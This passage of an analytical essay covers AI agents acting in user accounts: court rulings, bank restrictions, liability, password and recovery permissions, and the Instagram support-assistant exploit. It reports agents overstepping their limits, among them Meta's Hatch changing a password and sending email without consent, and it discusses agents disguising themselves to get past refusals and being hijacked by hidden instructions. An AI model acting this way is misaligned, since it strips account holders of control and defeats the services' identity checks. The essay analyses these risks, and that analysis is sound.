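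On 4 August 2026 the panel cancelled the injunction and held that the user, with the Assistant's help, was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers had only exchanged screenshots and instructions with the user's browser. The panel read the CFAA as covering access by a person, and treated the Assistant, however advanced, as a tool. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They thought Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who use an AI browser. They found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak.

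The panel held that Perplexity had not entered, so it did not need to decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal, the question answered in *Power Ventures*. The customer who did enter still has a contract with Amazon, and a footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling. In a comment on the post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where it leaves users, since Amazon might pursue them instead if Perplexity is not liable.

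The ruling is also narrow. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, advises developers that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built the product. That matters for Muse, whose browser runs on a computer in Meta's cloud. When Muse opens an Amazon page, Amazon's site is connected to that computer rather than the user's laptop, and a court could reasonably find that Meta had accessed the site. Amazon's popup relied on the company's contract with its customers and did not accuse anyone of hacking.

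Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and the court refused on 10 September, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court. Constantin reports that it accused Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something its own servers contradicted. Perplexity asked for a dismissal, and at a hearing on 20 November the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the suit and let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Neither side has yet won on the merits. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's machines connected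 to Amazon's in some version of the product, the main premise of the August ruling will not hold for that version.

### The banks close their doors

A bank has more to lose than a shop if it misjudges a login. On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, said on an earnings call that the bank would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. A spokeswoman confirmed that it does not let third parties log in with a customer's credentials, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Citigroup has the same policy. Both banks still let customers share balances and similar data through open banking, in which an approved intermediary can read the account over a controlled connection but cannot move money.

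Bank of America is limiting agents while it works out who would be liable for payments they authorise, and it wants a human to approve any money that leaves an account, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. Morgan Stanley has blocked outside agents altogether. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, also blocks them but is building connections that would let them look up balances and do research. Wells Fargo's new terms, in force from 24 November, let customers use agents at their own risk.

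Axios and Reuters both reported on the restrictions on 22 October. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which draws on both reports, Axios's sources said that some agents had attempted things their users had not asked for and that some had contacted the banks' call centres. The evidence for this is thin, and the banks are mostly acting on what could happen. The sources were unnamed, neither outlet confirmed that any customer had lost money, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen a rogue agent on its platforms. Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls* quotes Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, who gets a daily report on blocked agents, as saying of the number that "it's not many".

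Banks also have money at stake. An agent told to manage household cash might move it from a current account that pays about 0.1% to one that pays 3% or more. The Paypers cites an estimate that paying 3% on their interest-free deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The banks' security worry may still be sincere, but they have a financial reason to block agents rather than offer them safer access.

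### Who bears the loss from a shared login

Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, limits what customers can lose to unauthorised transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50, and one who waits can lose $500 or more. But under section 1005.2(m), a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer make transfers. This holds, according to the official commentary, even if the person went beyond what the customer had allowed.

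Suppose a woman gives her nephew her banking password so that he can pay the electricity bill, and he also sends himself $2,000. He had no authority to do that, and she can demand the money back from him. But the bank does not have to refund her, because it could not see what the two had agreed and she chose the nephew.

She would probably be in the same position if she gave the password to an AI agent. Software is not a "person" under the rule, so a court would have to decide how the rule applies to it. If the court followed the Ninth Circuit and treated the agent as her tool, the transfer would be her own. If it treated the company that runs the agent as the relevant person, she would have given that company her password. Either way, she would bear the loss until she notified the bank, unless she could recover it from the developer.

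The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation E, does not treat a customer as having given out her password if a thief tricked her into revealing it. Someone who types a password into a fake agent should therefore keep Regulation E's protection. The outcome is less clear when a genuine agent obeys an instruction hidden in an email, because the customer gave the agent her password willingly and the deception came afterwards.

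Banks are trying to settle such doubts by contract. From January 2027, JPMorgan's customers will agree that giving an agent access authorises everything it does, and Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction an agent initiates as the customer's. JPMorgan also forbids agents to log in, so it is a little odd that its terms make the customer pay if one does. The statute behind Regulation E does not let customers waive the rights it gives them, so a bank cannot use these terms to avoid a refund that the law requires.

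Regulators have not settled how to apply any of this to AI agents. The Paypers reports that they have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how a customer authorises an autonomous system and who is liable when it errs. A person in the banking industry told Reuters that a login cannot automatically be called unauthorised if the customer chose to share it. That is right on the customer's side, and it also makes sharing the login dangerous for her.

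### Choosing a helper, knowing who is acting

People have long had help with their accounts. A son reads the bank statement to a father with failing eyesight, and an assistant books her employer's flights. If the user could do each step by hand, it is hard to see why the service should object to software doing it. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, believes that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool, both legally and technically. Goldman warns that if every website could attach legal penalties to its preferences about visitors, people would risk serious liability for ordinary browsing unless they first checked each site's terms.

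The choice of helper also matters because services have interests that differ from their customers'. Amazon made more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, and Perplexity accused it of wanting to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for the adverts. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, which some customers would count as a benefit.

The service's case is stronger on security. A bank cannot easily tell an agent with a customer's password from the customer, so the first sign of a hijacked agent may be a transfer that looks exactly like the customer's own. Kaba's letter cites reports that attackers could turn Comet against its user to steal data. A service also has to protect its other customers, and it will often have to investigate when something goes wrong. It can't do this well if software presents itself as a person.

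Both interests are legitimate. The need to know who is acting justifies requiring agents to declare themselves, and perhaps limiting their ability to move money or change a password. It is a weaker reason for excluding a well-behaved agent that only compares the prices of coffee filters. The customer's freedom to choose a helper is a reason for a court or legislature to restrain services that refuse agents too broadly, but it does not entitle an agent to get round a refusal by disguising itself. Implied authority is unlikely to cover such a disguise, since few people would risk losing their account to buy coffee filters.

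### If the agent identified itself

Much of the dispute has been about agents not identifying themselves as agents. The usual way to do so is through the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to name itself. Perplexity declined to use one that marked the Assistant as an agent. Amazon also complains that Muse does not identify itself, and Meta has said it is developing a protocol called Poppy to signal when a personal agent is acting for a customer.

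With a label on the agent, the service could tell its actions from the customer's, limit them, and stop the agent without locking the customer out, as it could if the agent had its own account. A label would also make a customer's notice to her bank under Regulation E more useful, because a bank that cannot tell the agent from the customer may only be able to act on it by changing her credentials. Some services would let a labelled agent in. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, confirmed in September that Muse could complete purchases through its platform.

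But any program can send any user-agent string. A fraudulent agent could present itself as Muse or as an ordinary browser, so only honest agents would be easy to block. Signed credentials would make impersonation harder, but even a perfectly verified identity would show the bank only which agent was acting, not whether the customer had asked for this transfer.

Labelling an agent also doesn't settle whether the service must let it in. Kaba's letter separately demands that Perplexity identify its agent and that it respect Amazon's decisions about agents. Amazon told the court that a user-agent string would let it block the Assistant, and Perplexity could reasonably have expected Amazon to do so. Amazon applies the same two conditions to its own Buy for Me feature, which shops on other companies' websites, by having it identify itself and letting brands opt out. Amazon's position is consistent,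 but it means customers can use an agent only where the service agrees.

A US rule would have stopped banks from refusing an AI agent access to a customer's account data merely because it was an outsider, provided the agent identified itself and had the customer's authorisation. The CFPB issued the rule in October 2024 under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law on financial regulation. It required banks to share account data with authorised third parties free of charge, through a dedicated interface that didn't use the customer's password. It did not require banks to let third parties move money. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026, but who counts as a customer's authorised representative was still undecided.

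## Changing a password or a security setting

Once an account holder and a service have both given an agent access, it can often open the settings page as easily as any other. Because those settings control who can log in later, a mistake there can last beyond the agent's task and may lock out the person who would ordinarily correct it.

### The Hatch password change

In September 2026, Jyoti Mann reported in The Information that an employee had complained that Meta's agent Hatch had gone into Gmail and changed the password of a health-tracking account without consent. Meta released Hatch under the name Muse shortly afterward.

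Other testers also complained about Hatch, according to *Meta’s internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent found it changing passwords* (Drecksler, 2026). Hatch sent an email without approval, even though its user had explicitly told it to ask first. It also moved a tester's Chase Travel points into a Hyatt account instead of booking a hotel. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, got Hatch to reveal a password by emailing the account it had access to.

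Neither Kumari nor Drecksler says what task the employee gave Hatch, so the password change is hard to judge. A request for last week's step count would not have suggested a new password, but a request to get back into the health account would have come close to asking for one, and the complaint would then be that Hatch should have checked first. They also don't say whether Hatch used the settings page or a reset link, where the new password went, how the employee found out, or whether the employee was ever locked out. Their descriptions support a narrower claim, that an agent with access to a person's mailbox changed the password of a different account and that the person says they had not agreed to it.

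The only evidence for that claim is one employee's account, reported by a journalist. Meta has conceded the general point, since Sheasha writes that letting the agent run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". A person familiar with the work said the incidents happened before Meta added an approval step. But unrequested acts continued after the launch. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* describes an employee's complaint that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta called the cases Reuters had collected "isolated incidents". Its terms of service hold users responsible for what the agent does, so what they agree to when they connect it matters.

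### Why the change needs its own permission

The employee had presumably agreed to let Hatch use Gmail, and perhaps the health-tracking site, but this arguably did not cover setting a new password.

1. Someone who lets an agent act in an account keeps control of the account. Control here means deciding who can get in and when they have to leave.
2. Changing the password alters who can get in afterwards. It can shut out the account holder and end sessions on other devices.
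3. Permission to act under someone's control does not include permission to alter that control.
4. So an agent that has permission to act in an account needs further permission to change its password.

Step 1 describes what people ordinarily do when they get help. The Restatement of Agency includes this in its definition of an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. People do sometimes give up control of an account altogether, as when a club's treasurer hands the bank login to a successor, but a person who asks for their sleep data is not doing that.

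Step 2 is about how services work. Athenty's *Profile — Security*, the documentation of a small online service, describes a common arrangement: after a password change, the service ends every other active session and leaves the current one signed in. This is sensible when the account holder makes the change, because it signs out any intruder. If an agent makes the change in its own browser, the agent stays signed in and the account holder's phone and laptop are signed out. Some services leave other sessions alone, and an account holder who logs in with a passkey may notice nothing, but the argument depends only on this outcome being possible.

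The argument depends mostly on step 3, so that is the step a critic should challenge. The reason to accept it is that people tolerate lending an agent a password because they expect to be able to end its access by changing the password if it misbehaves. An agent that changes the password first removes the condition on which they agreed, even if it means no harm and reports the new password immediately.

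Under Step 3, permission to use a credential does not by itself include permission to replace it. An office manager may have the locks changed without calling the owner, and a system administrator resets passwords all day, but they have permission to do so because managing access is their job. Permission needs no special wording, so a request such as "Give my health account a better password" is enough.

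The argument also doesn't depend on how much harm the agent does. Deleting ten years of email is worse than setting a new password that the account holder learns a minute later, but after the deletion the account holder still decides who gets into the account. An agent told to tidy an inbox may lack authority for the deletion too, but the reason would be that nobody wanted the email deleted.

### Harmless, helpful or unavoidable changes

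The account holder can often undo a change to a password or security setting. The attackers who exploited Meta's support assistant took over the Instagram account of Jane Wong, a security researcher. She said it took her about 5 to 10 minutes to get it back, according to Khaleej Times. But she had once worked at Meta and was dealing with an outside attack, so her case is a poor guide to how long an ordinary user would need to undo a change made by their own agent.

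The account holder can undo a change only if they know about it and have another way into the account. An agent that sorts the mailbox may file the service's notice of the change as routine before anyone reads it. On some encrypted services, stored data may stay unreadable after a password reset because the old password protected the encryption key. A quick, complete repair would make an unauthorized change matter less, but the agent would still have lacked permission to make it.

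The agent might instead change a password to help the account holder, for example after reading a genuine notice that a breach has exposed a service's customer passwords. Any security adviser would recommend the change, and many people would put it off for months. But the agent can't easily tell whether changing the password would help. Fraudsters have long sent emails that announce a breach and urge the reader to set a new password, so an agent that acts on such messages unprompted gives strangers a way to trigger password changes. The agent also may not know that the account holder's partner or a thermostat uses the old password. If the agent warned the account holder instead, they would still get most of the benefit.

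The case for an AI agent changing a password unasked is stronger if a thief is in the account while the account holder is on a long flight. This is close to the emergencies in which the law lets a human agent act without permission, and an AI agent that locked the thief out would have a decent defence. Few leaks are this urgent. Account holders who want such protection can also ask for it beforehand, which gives the agent the further permission it needs.

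An expired password is the most awkward case. Suppose an employee asks an agent to file an expenses claim, and the system accepts the old password but requires a new one before going further. The change looks "necessary" in the sense of section 2.02 of the Restatement, since the agent cannot file the claim without it. But the request for a new password is meant for the employee, whose password it is. If the agent sets one, it will know a password that the employee does not, possibly for the same system that holds the employee's salary details. A human assistant would call the employee first, and an AI agent can send a message just as easily.

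Some employers give an agent its own account, with a credential vault that replaces the password on a schedule. The agent doesn't need to ask about each replacement because the employer has approved them in advance. An individual could do the same by telling the agent to choose a new password whenever one expires and save it in their password manager. Without such an arrangement, an agent whose task is blocked should ask before changing a password.

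### Settings that outlast a new password

The same argument applies to any setting that determines who can get into an account. Some changes to these settings are more lasting than others, in that they persist longer if the account holder does nothing and are harder to reverse with what the account holder still has. The table runs from the least lasting to the most, though the order is approximate because services vary.

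| Change | Effect on who can get in | What reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| New password | Shuts out anyone who knows only the old one | A reset, if the account holder still controls the recovery address |
| New trusted device | Lets a browser or phone skip the second factor | Expiry, often after some weeks, or removal in the settings |
| New access token | Lets a program in without the password | Expiry or revocation; a new password may not affect it |
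| Access for another person | Lets that person in with their own credentials | Removal, though the person keeps whatever they copied |
| New second factor | Shuts out an account holder who has the right password but not the new device | Recovery codes or help from the service |
| New recovery email or phone | Determines whom the service will believe when a credential is lost | A challenge from the old address, where the service allows one, or help from the service |

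A new password is listed first because it is the least lasting change, even though a changed password is what made Hatch notorious. The account holder will notice it at the next login and can replace it if they control the mailbox. The other changes can all survive that replacement. For example, an agent might create an access token to make the next errand faster. If the account holder later notices something strange and changes the password, as most people would, the token may still work.

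*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a flaw in Meta's support assistant let attackers reset the passwords of accounts that had no second factor and take them over. A second factor can keep out a thief who has the new password, but it will also keep out an account holder who has the new password if somebody else has the device.

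For this reason, even switching on a second factor is a change of control. At Athenty, the user scans a secret into an authenticator app and receives eight recovery codes, which are shown only once. If an agent goes through these steps, the secret and the codes appear on the agent's screen and perhaps nowhere else. An agent that did this to help would make the account much safer from strangers, but it might lock the owner out for days.

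The recovery address matters even more than the password. Social Media Today's *Hackers continue to exploit Meta's AI agents* describes attackers who gained control of an account just by asking the assistant to reassign its email address. Some software designers already protect the address more heavily than the password. According to Makerkit's *Security Settings*, the documentation for a kit for building web applications, users must enter their current password to set a new one, but to change their email address they must follow links sent to both the old address and the new one. This is a good check against a thief, but it is weaker against an agent because the agent may be able to open the old mailbox.

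How long a change's effects last is a reasonable guide to how clear the permission for it should be. "Make my account more secure" could fairly cover a stronger password that the agent saves where the account holder will find it, but it hardly covers a new recovery phone number, which the account holder might not discover until they need to recover the account. Duration is only one measure of seriousness, though. A ten-minute session is long enough to empty a bank account, and a lost password does the most harm when the account holder needs the account that evening.

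### Acts that a power of attorney has to name

The law already treats some acts as too consequential for a general permission to cover. A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, appoints another to act in money matters or other business, sometimes for years and sometimes after the principal can no longer supervise. Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model statute that many American states have adopted, lists acts that the appointed person may do only if the document expressly authorizes them.

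Utah's version of the list, in Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024), includes making a gift, creating or ending a trust, changing rights of survivorship (which pass jointly owned property to the surviving owner), changing a beneficiary designation and delegating the authority to someone else. California has a similar list in *Probate Code section 4264*. Lawyers call such acts "hot powers", according to *Powers of Attorney*, a practitioners' guide to Virginia law.

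Two items on the Utah list have close counterparts among account settings. Delegating authority resembles adding another person to an account, because either way someone the principal did not choose can now act. A beneficiary designation resembles a recovery address, because each goes unused for years and then determines who receives something valuable, when the owner may be unable to object.

The drafters' reasons for requiring express authority apply only partly to AI agents. The Vermont Legislature's *Summary of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) explains that certain acts under a power of attorney need express language because of their "enhanced risk to the principal's estate plan". The owner of a health-tracking account worries instead about whether they can still dismiss the agent. A principal who has granted a power of attorney may also be too ill to notice what the agent is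 doing, while most account holders can read a message.

A summary published by the Maine Legislature gives a reason that fits accounts better. The Act obliges banks and others to accept the appointed person's authority but does not require them to investigate that person or the acts in question. It partly compensates by imposing stricter requirements for granting authority that could dissipate the principal's property or alter the estate plan. Similarly, when an agent uses a valid session, the service has little way of finding out what the account holder agreed to, so any safeguard has to come from the terms of the permission.

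The list also helps answer the argument that an agent may make a change because it would be a favour to the user. A gift can benefit a principal, for instance by reducing estate tax, but the appointed person still may not make one unless the document expressly allows it. The statute covers formal documents, which people don't sign before asking an AI agent to look up step counts. It still shows that a broad general permission can exclude certain acts unless the person granting it names them.

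### Logging in again, and waiting

Services draw a similar line between using an account and changing who can use it. The code-hosting site GitHub asks a logged-in user to authenticate again before adding a key that programs can use to connect, authorising an outside application or changing an email address. It calls the state that follows "sudo mode", after a command that temporarily gives a user an administrator's powers. Smaller services have also adopted the practice. According to Blockbax's *New security features* (2026), the company began asking users in July 2026 to confirm their identity before changing their email address, password or second factor. It also sends an email so that a user who did not make the change can act quickly.

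Some services require fresh proof of identity before a password or security setting can be changed, because an open session shows only that somebody logged in earlier. These checks were designed with thieves and unattended laptops in mind, but they are relevant to agents too, since these services do not treat an open session as permission to make such changes.

Requiring a fresh login does not reliably stop an agent, because an agent that knows the password can log in. GitHub's login check also stays satisfied for two hours after the last sensitive action. If the account holder passes it to add a key and then hands the same browser to an agent within that time, the agent can make further changes without logging in again.

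Apple introduced Stolen Device Protection on the iPhone in January 2024 because thieves were watching people type their passcodes and then taking their phones. When the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, changing the Apple Account password requires a face or fingerprint scan, an hour's wait and a second scan. Entering the passcode does not replace either scan. The scans require something the thief cannot have learned, and the wait gives the owner time to find out and react.

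A face scan and an hour's delay would both help against an agent that oversteps. An agent can't pass the scan, and an account holder who gets a message during the hour can stop the change before it takes effect. The delay causes little inconvenience, because people seldom need a new password within the hour. When they do, it is often because a thief is already in the account, so a delay that applied everywhere would sometimes protect the thief. Apple partly avoids this problem by skipping the delay in familiar places.

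A few companies have begun to apply fresh authentication to agents. Hypr's AgentPass, a product for businesses, requires a human supervisor to authorise an agent's sensitive operations with a passkey, according to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*. Even an agent that has everything else it needs for the operation must wait for a person to unlock the passkey.

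### Software that changes passwords on request

The password managers LastPass and Dashlane offered automatic password changers in 2014, and Google announced one for Chrome in May 2025. If software has been changing people's passwords for more than a decade with little complaint, perhaps an agent needs no special permission to do so.

In rough outline, Chrome offers to change a password when a person logs in to a site with one that it recognises from a known leak. If the person accepts and the feature supports the site, Chrome generates a strong password, enters it in the site's form and saves it in Google Password Manager. Google asked websites to prepare by labelling their password fields and providing a standard address that leads to the password-change form.

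With Chrome's password-change feature, the account holder starts the change, or at least accepts it, and knows which site it concerns. Chrome saves the new password and fills it in at the next login, so the account holder does not have to learn it from anybody. Changing the password is the whole task, and the account holder agrees to nothing else. The feature therefore has the further permission that the argument requires.

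A password change can still go wrong if the site accepts the new password before the browser has saved it, or if the account holder has a second password manager that keeps offering the old one. A relative who shares the account will find that the password no longer works, but the account holder has at least had the chance to consider the relative first.

Some newer products handle logins for agents, and account holders could easily overestimate what they have approved. 1Password for Agents works with Muse and several of its rivals. Engadget's *1Password will let you hand your data security over to your preferred AI agent* explains that 1Password tells the user which agent is requesting a login and why, and if the user approves, fills in the credential without showing it to the model. The approval lasts for one session and covers only the items the user chose.

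The user approves a login, but once logged in, the agent may be able to open the settings page. If the service asks for the current password, an agent that has never seen it can't continue unless 1Password fills it in again. If the service requires only a logged-in session, the login approval does nothing to prevent the agent from setting a new password. The agent would also know the new password, because it would be created outside the vault that hid the old one.

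General-purpose agents will no doubt change passwords too. In September 2025 Google said that Chrome's own agent would replace leaked passwords with one click on sites such as Spotify and Duolingo. A person who tells an agent to replace every leaked password authorizes it to act on dozens of accounts, but may not have had in mind the account they share with a sister or the one they use to pay the mortgage. The person's intent is much clearer when Chrome names a single site and waits for a click.

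## Recovering an account

An agent that changes a password on the settings page has already logged in with a credential the service accepted, but recovery begins without one. Whoever starts recovery claims to own the account and to be locked out of it, and the service has to decide whether to believe them. If it believes the wrong person, that person gets a working credential, and the real owner then has to prove that the account is theirs.

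An agent that completes a recovery makes this claim in the account holder's name, so it needs the holder's permission both to make the claim and to access the account.

### What a service accepts as proof

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, sets rules for logging in to federal services online. Companies such as Meta don't have to follow them. SP 800-63B-4, the volume on credentials in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), defines recovery more narrowly than most people would. Recovery is for people who have lost control of the credentials they need. Someone who has forgotten a password but can still log in with a passkey is only adding a new credential.

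A federal service must offer at least one of four methods. Each depends on an assumption about who is at the other end.

| Method | Main rules | What the service assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | A long random code that the holder keeps offline. It works once, and the service then issues another | Whoever types the code is the person who stored it |
| Issued recovery code | At least six digits, or a link, sent to an address the holder confirmed earlier. It lasts up to 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post in the contiguous US (30 days elsewhere) | Only the holder receives messages there |
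| Recovery contact | A code sent to a trusted associate whom the holder named earlier, with up to 24 extra hours to pass it on | The associate will give the code only to the holder |
| Repeated identity proofing | The service repeats checks it made when it first established who the holder was, and compares the result with the account | The person now presenting the evidence is the person it describes |

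Entering a recovery code proves only that someone received or found it. Users are told to keep saved codes offline, for instance on paper, which would put them out of reach of most agents, but many people take a screenshot that ends up in a folder the agent can search. Repeated identity proofing is the hardest recovery method to delegate to software, especially if the service compares a face or fingerprint with a stored sample.

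The proof required for recovery depends on how well the account was protected. An account that normally needs one factor to log in can be recovered with one recovery code. An account with two factors requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code and a credential that still works, or repeated identity proofing. The same options apply at the highest of NIST's three levels of login security, except that a holder who originally proved their identity in a supervised, in-person session must pass a biometric comparison. Requiring two codes assumes that a thief who gets one will have trouble getting the other, but an agent that reads both the mailbox and the folder of screenshots may easily get both.

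Every recovery must also trigger a notice to the holder, with instructions for anyone who did not request it. The service must support sending these notices to at least two addresses. If the only address on file is the one that received the recovery code, a notice must also go by post. This is a sensible precaution against a thief who has access to the holder's email and could delete the notice there. It would also help a holder whose agent had archived the emailed notice.

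The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, advises services that fall back on identity checks to make them at least as strong as the check used to set up the account (*Recommended Account Recovery Practices for FIDO Relying Parties*, 2019). Otherwise a thief can skip the login page and get in through the weaker recovery check. The advice is less useful for a social network that lets people sign up under any name, because the service never established who they were.

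### When the account holder asks for help

Suppose a woman loses her phone, can't get into Instagram, and tells her agent to get the account back. Her explicit request authorizes the agent to pursue recovery, but it is harder to say which steps the agent should carry out itself.

The agent can help the account holder in several ways without telling Instagram anything about who is asking. It can find the official recovery page, which is useful when fraudsters run imitations, and check her mail for a notice that somebody changed the account's email address. According to Infobae's *Cómo recuperar una cuenta de Instagram hackeada* (2026), a genuine notice includes an option to reverse the change. The agent can also work out which phone she used when she opened the account, draft her answers and remind her when a link is about to expire.

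Other steps are evidence of identity, and their value depends on who performs them. Infobae describes several in Instagram's process in late November. A captcha is meant to confirm that a person is typing, so an agent that solves it gives a false answer even if its user owns the account. Meta also asks for a secure email address that only the account holder can open, so a mailbox the agent reads does not qualify. If the account contains photographs of its owner, Instagram may ask for a video of the owner turning their head from side to side. Meta says it uses video because people can digitally alter photographs and identity documents. An agent that generated such a video would defeat the check, even if its user were honest.

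A reasonable test is whether a step would be equally useful to the service no matter who did it. By this test, the agent can find the right page, but the woman has to appear in the video herself. The test is less clear for questions about the account. When an account has no photographs of its owner, an automated message asks for the email address or phone number used to register it and the type of device. The agent can look these up, but if it also sends them, the answers show Instagram only that somebody could search her old mail. She should at least read the answers and send them herself.

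This restriction may seem fussy, since the owner wants her account back and people often help their relatives through recovery. A father reads out the code on his phone, for example, and his son types it in. Somebody who finds a screen difficult to use may have no other way to recover an account.

The objection is largely right about codes. The father received the code and chose to hand it over, and the woman can do the same, if the service allows a helper, by reading the message herself and telling the agent to enter the code. The objection is weaker for a captcha or a video, where the service requires something that only a person, or only this person, can honestly supply. A service can accommodate people who need help by giving the helper a separate role. NIST's recovery contact is one example, since the associate passes on a code without pretending to be the account holder.

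The agent also has less reason than usual to believe that the account belongs to its user, because the user has no working login to offer as evidence. The user may have lost access because a former partner changed the password on the partner's own account, or because an employer closed an account that it owned. Users can't authorise an agent to claim an account that isn't theirs, and the agent may hear only their side of the story. If the user completes the identity checks, the service can still discover that they are the wrong person, but an agent that completes the checks for them may help them get past the service, which is the only party checking.

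If a phone is stolen, its owner may need to cancel the credentials on it quickly. NIST requires only one factor to report a loss, because leaving a compromised credential active usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. An agent can reasonably help its user report the loss before either of them starts recovering the account.

### When nobody asked

Suppose an agent is fetching sleep data from a health-tracking site when the site rejects the password. The login page has a link to reset a forgotten password. If the agent follows it, the site may receive exactly the same request as it would from an owner who had forgotten the password.

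An agent whose login fails doesn't know that the account holder has lost her credentials. She may have changed the password herself, or the service may have suspended the account or be blocking automated visitors. If she only asked the agent for her sleep data, she has not authorised it to tell the site that she cannot get in.

An agent might instead request the reset link and leave it unopened. The old password keeps working, but the account holder receives an email warning of a possible attack. AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover*, an analysis of how support agents should handle such requests, points out that repeated verification messages wear people down and make a fraudster who writes next, posing as support staff, more believable. The agent should report that the login failed and ask whether the password has changed.

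If Hatch changed the employee's password through a reset link, it told the health-tracking service that the employee had lost the old one, though the employee may still have known it.

### Instagram's support assistant

Services have good reason to make recovery easier. *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better* (Dissent, 2024) reports that the attorneys general wrote to Meta in March 2024 about a dramatic rise in complaints from Facebook and Instagram users who had lost their accounts to hackers or could not get into them. Getting an Instagram account back could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). Meta announced its support assistant in December 2025, and by March 2026 the assistant could reset passwords. On the product page, Meta promised "Solutions, not just suggestions," according to 404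 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

The assistant was meant to help people who could not log in by having a reset link sent to their email address. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), sent to Nebraska's attorney general on 5 June, the system did not properly check that the address the requester gave was the one on the account. A stranger could therefore supply their own address, receive the reset link for someone else's account and choose a new password. News outlets quoted matching passages from Meta's letter to Maine's attorney general.

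Meta's filing with Maine dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) relays a report that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March, so the abuse may have begun earlier. It is also unclear when the abuse ended. Meta says that on the day it found the exploitation, it switched off the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled every reset link the path had produced. A Meta spokesman said on 1 June that the issue was resolved, but a few days later Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported new complaints and a claim by some developers, which nobody has publicly confirmed, that Meta had only removed a button. Whittaker places the end of the attacks in the first week of June.

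The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and a notification date of 19 June. Whittaker reported that Meta had notified "at least" that many. But in the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 residents an upper bound, because some of the people who reset a password may have been the accounts' real owners. If Meta counted the same way nationally, 20,225 is also an upper bound.

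Internal documents suggest that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts, of which attackers breached 20,000, according to The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), a New York Times report. The attackers changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts. Short usernames can be valuable, and Krebs on Security relays the hackers' claim that the ones they took could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

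Android Authority, citing the same internal documents, says Meta paused only the Instagram password-recovery experiment and kept its wider plans for AI support. Dagens PS's *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*, a later Swedish report, says Meta now intends to bring the function to more countries.

### Whether a second factor stopped the attackers

Early reports disagreed on whether the method bypassed two-factor authentication. Global News' *Meta says hackers can no longer access accounts through its AI chatbot* (2026) described a video in which an attacker appeared to get around it, and Android Authority also reported a bypass. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published a video of the method said that it had failed on every account with a second factor. Their statement is some evidence against a bypass, since people advertising an exploit don't usually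 understate what it can do.

Treating the reset and the login as separate events resolves much of the disagreement. Meta says that an attacker who had reset a password could then log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Engadget corrected its story on 10 June to say that attackers had sought resets for protected accounts but had not taken them over. The second factor blocked the login but not the reset, so people who saw a reset go through could reasonably think that the attackers had bypassed two-factor authentication.

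The letter establishes how the system was supposed to behave and what Meta believes happened. It is weaker evidence that no account protected by a second factor was breached, because Meta counted only accounts without one. Protected accounts may explain some of the gap between the 34,000 affected and the 20,000 breached, though the published figures do not break it down. Their owners could also have suffered some harm, because if an attacker completed the reset, the old password stopped working even though the attacker never got in.

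### A faulty check or a misplaced power

Meta says that the support tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in separate code that should have compared the email addresses. This is plausible, because the assistant's job was to pass on a request, and a plain web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent the same links. In the published demonstrations, attackers just gave the assistant a new address, without arguing with it or tricking it in any elaborate way.

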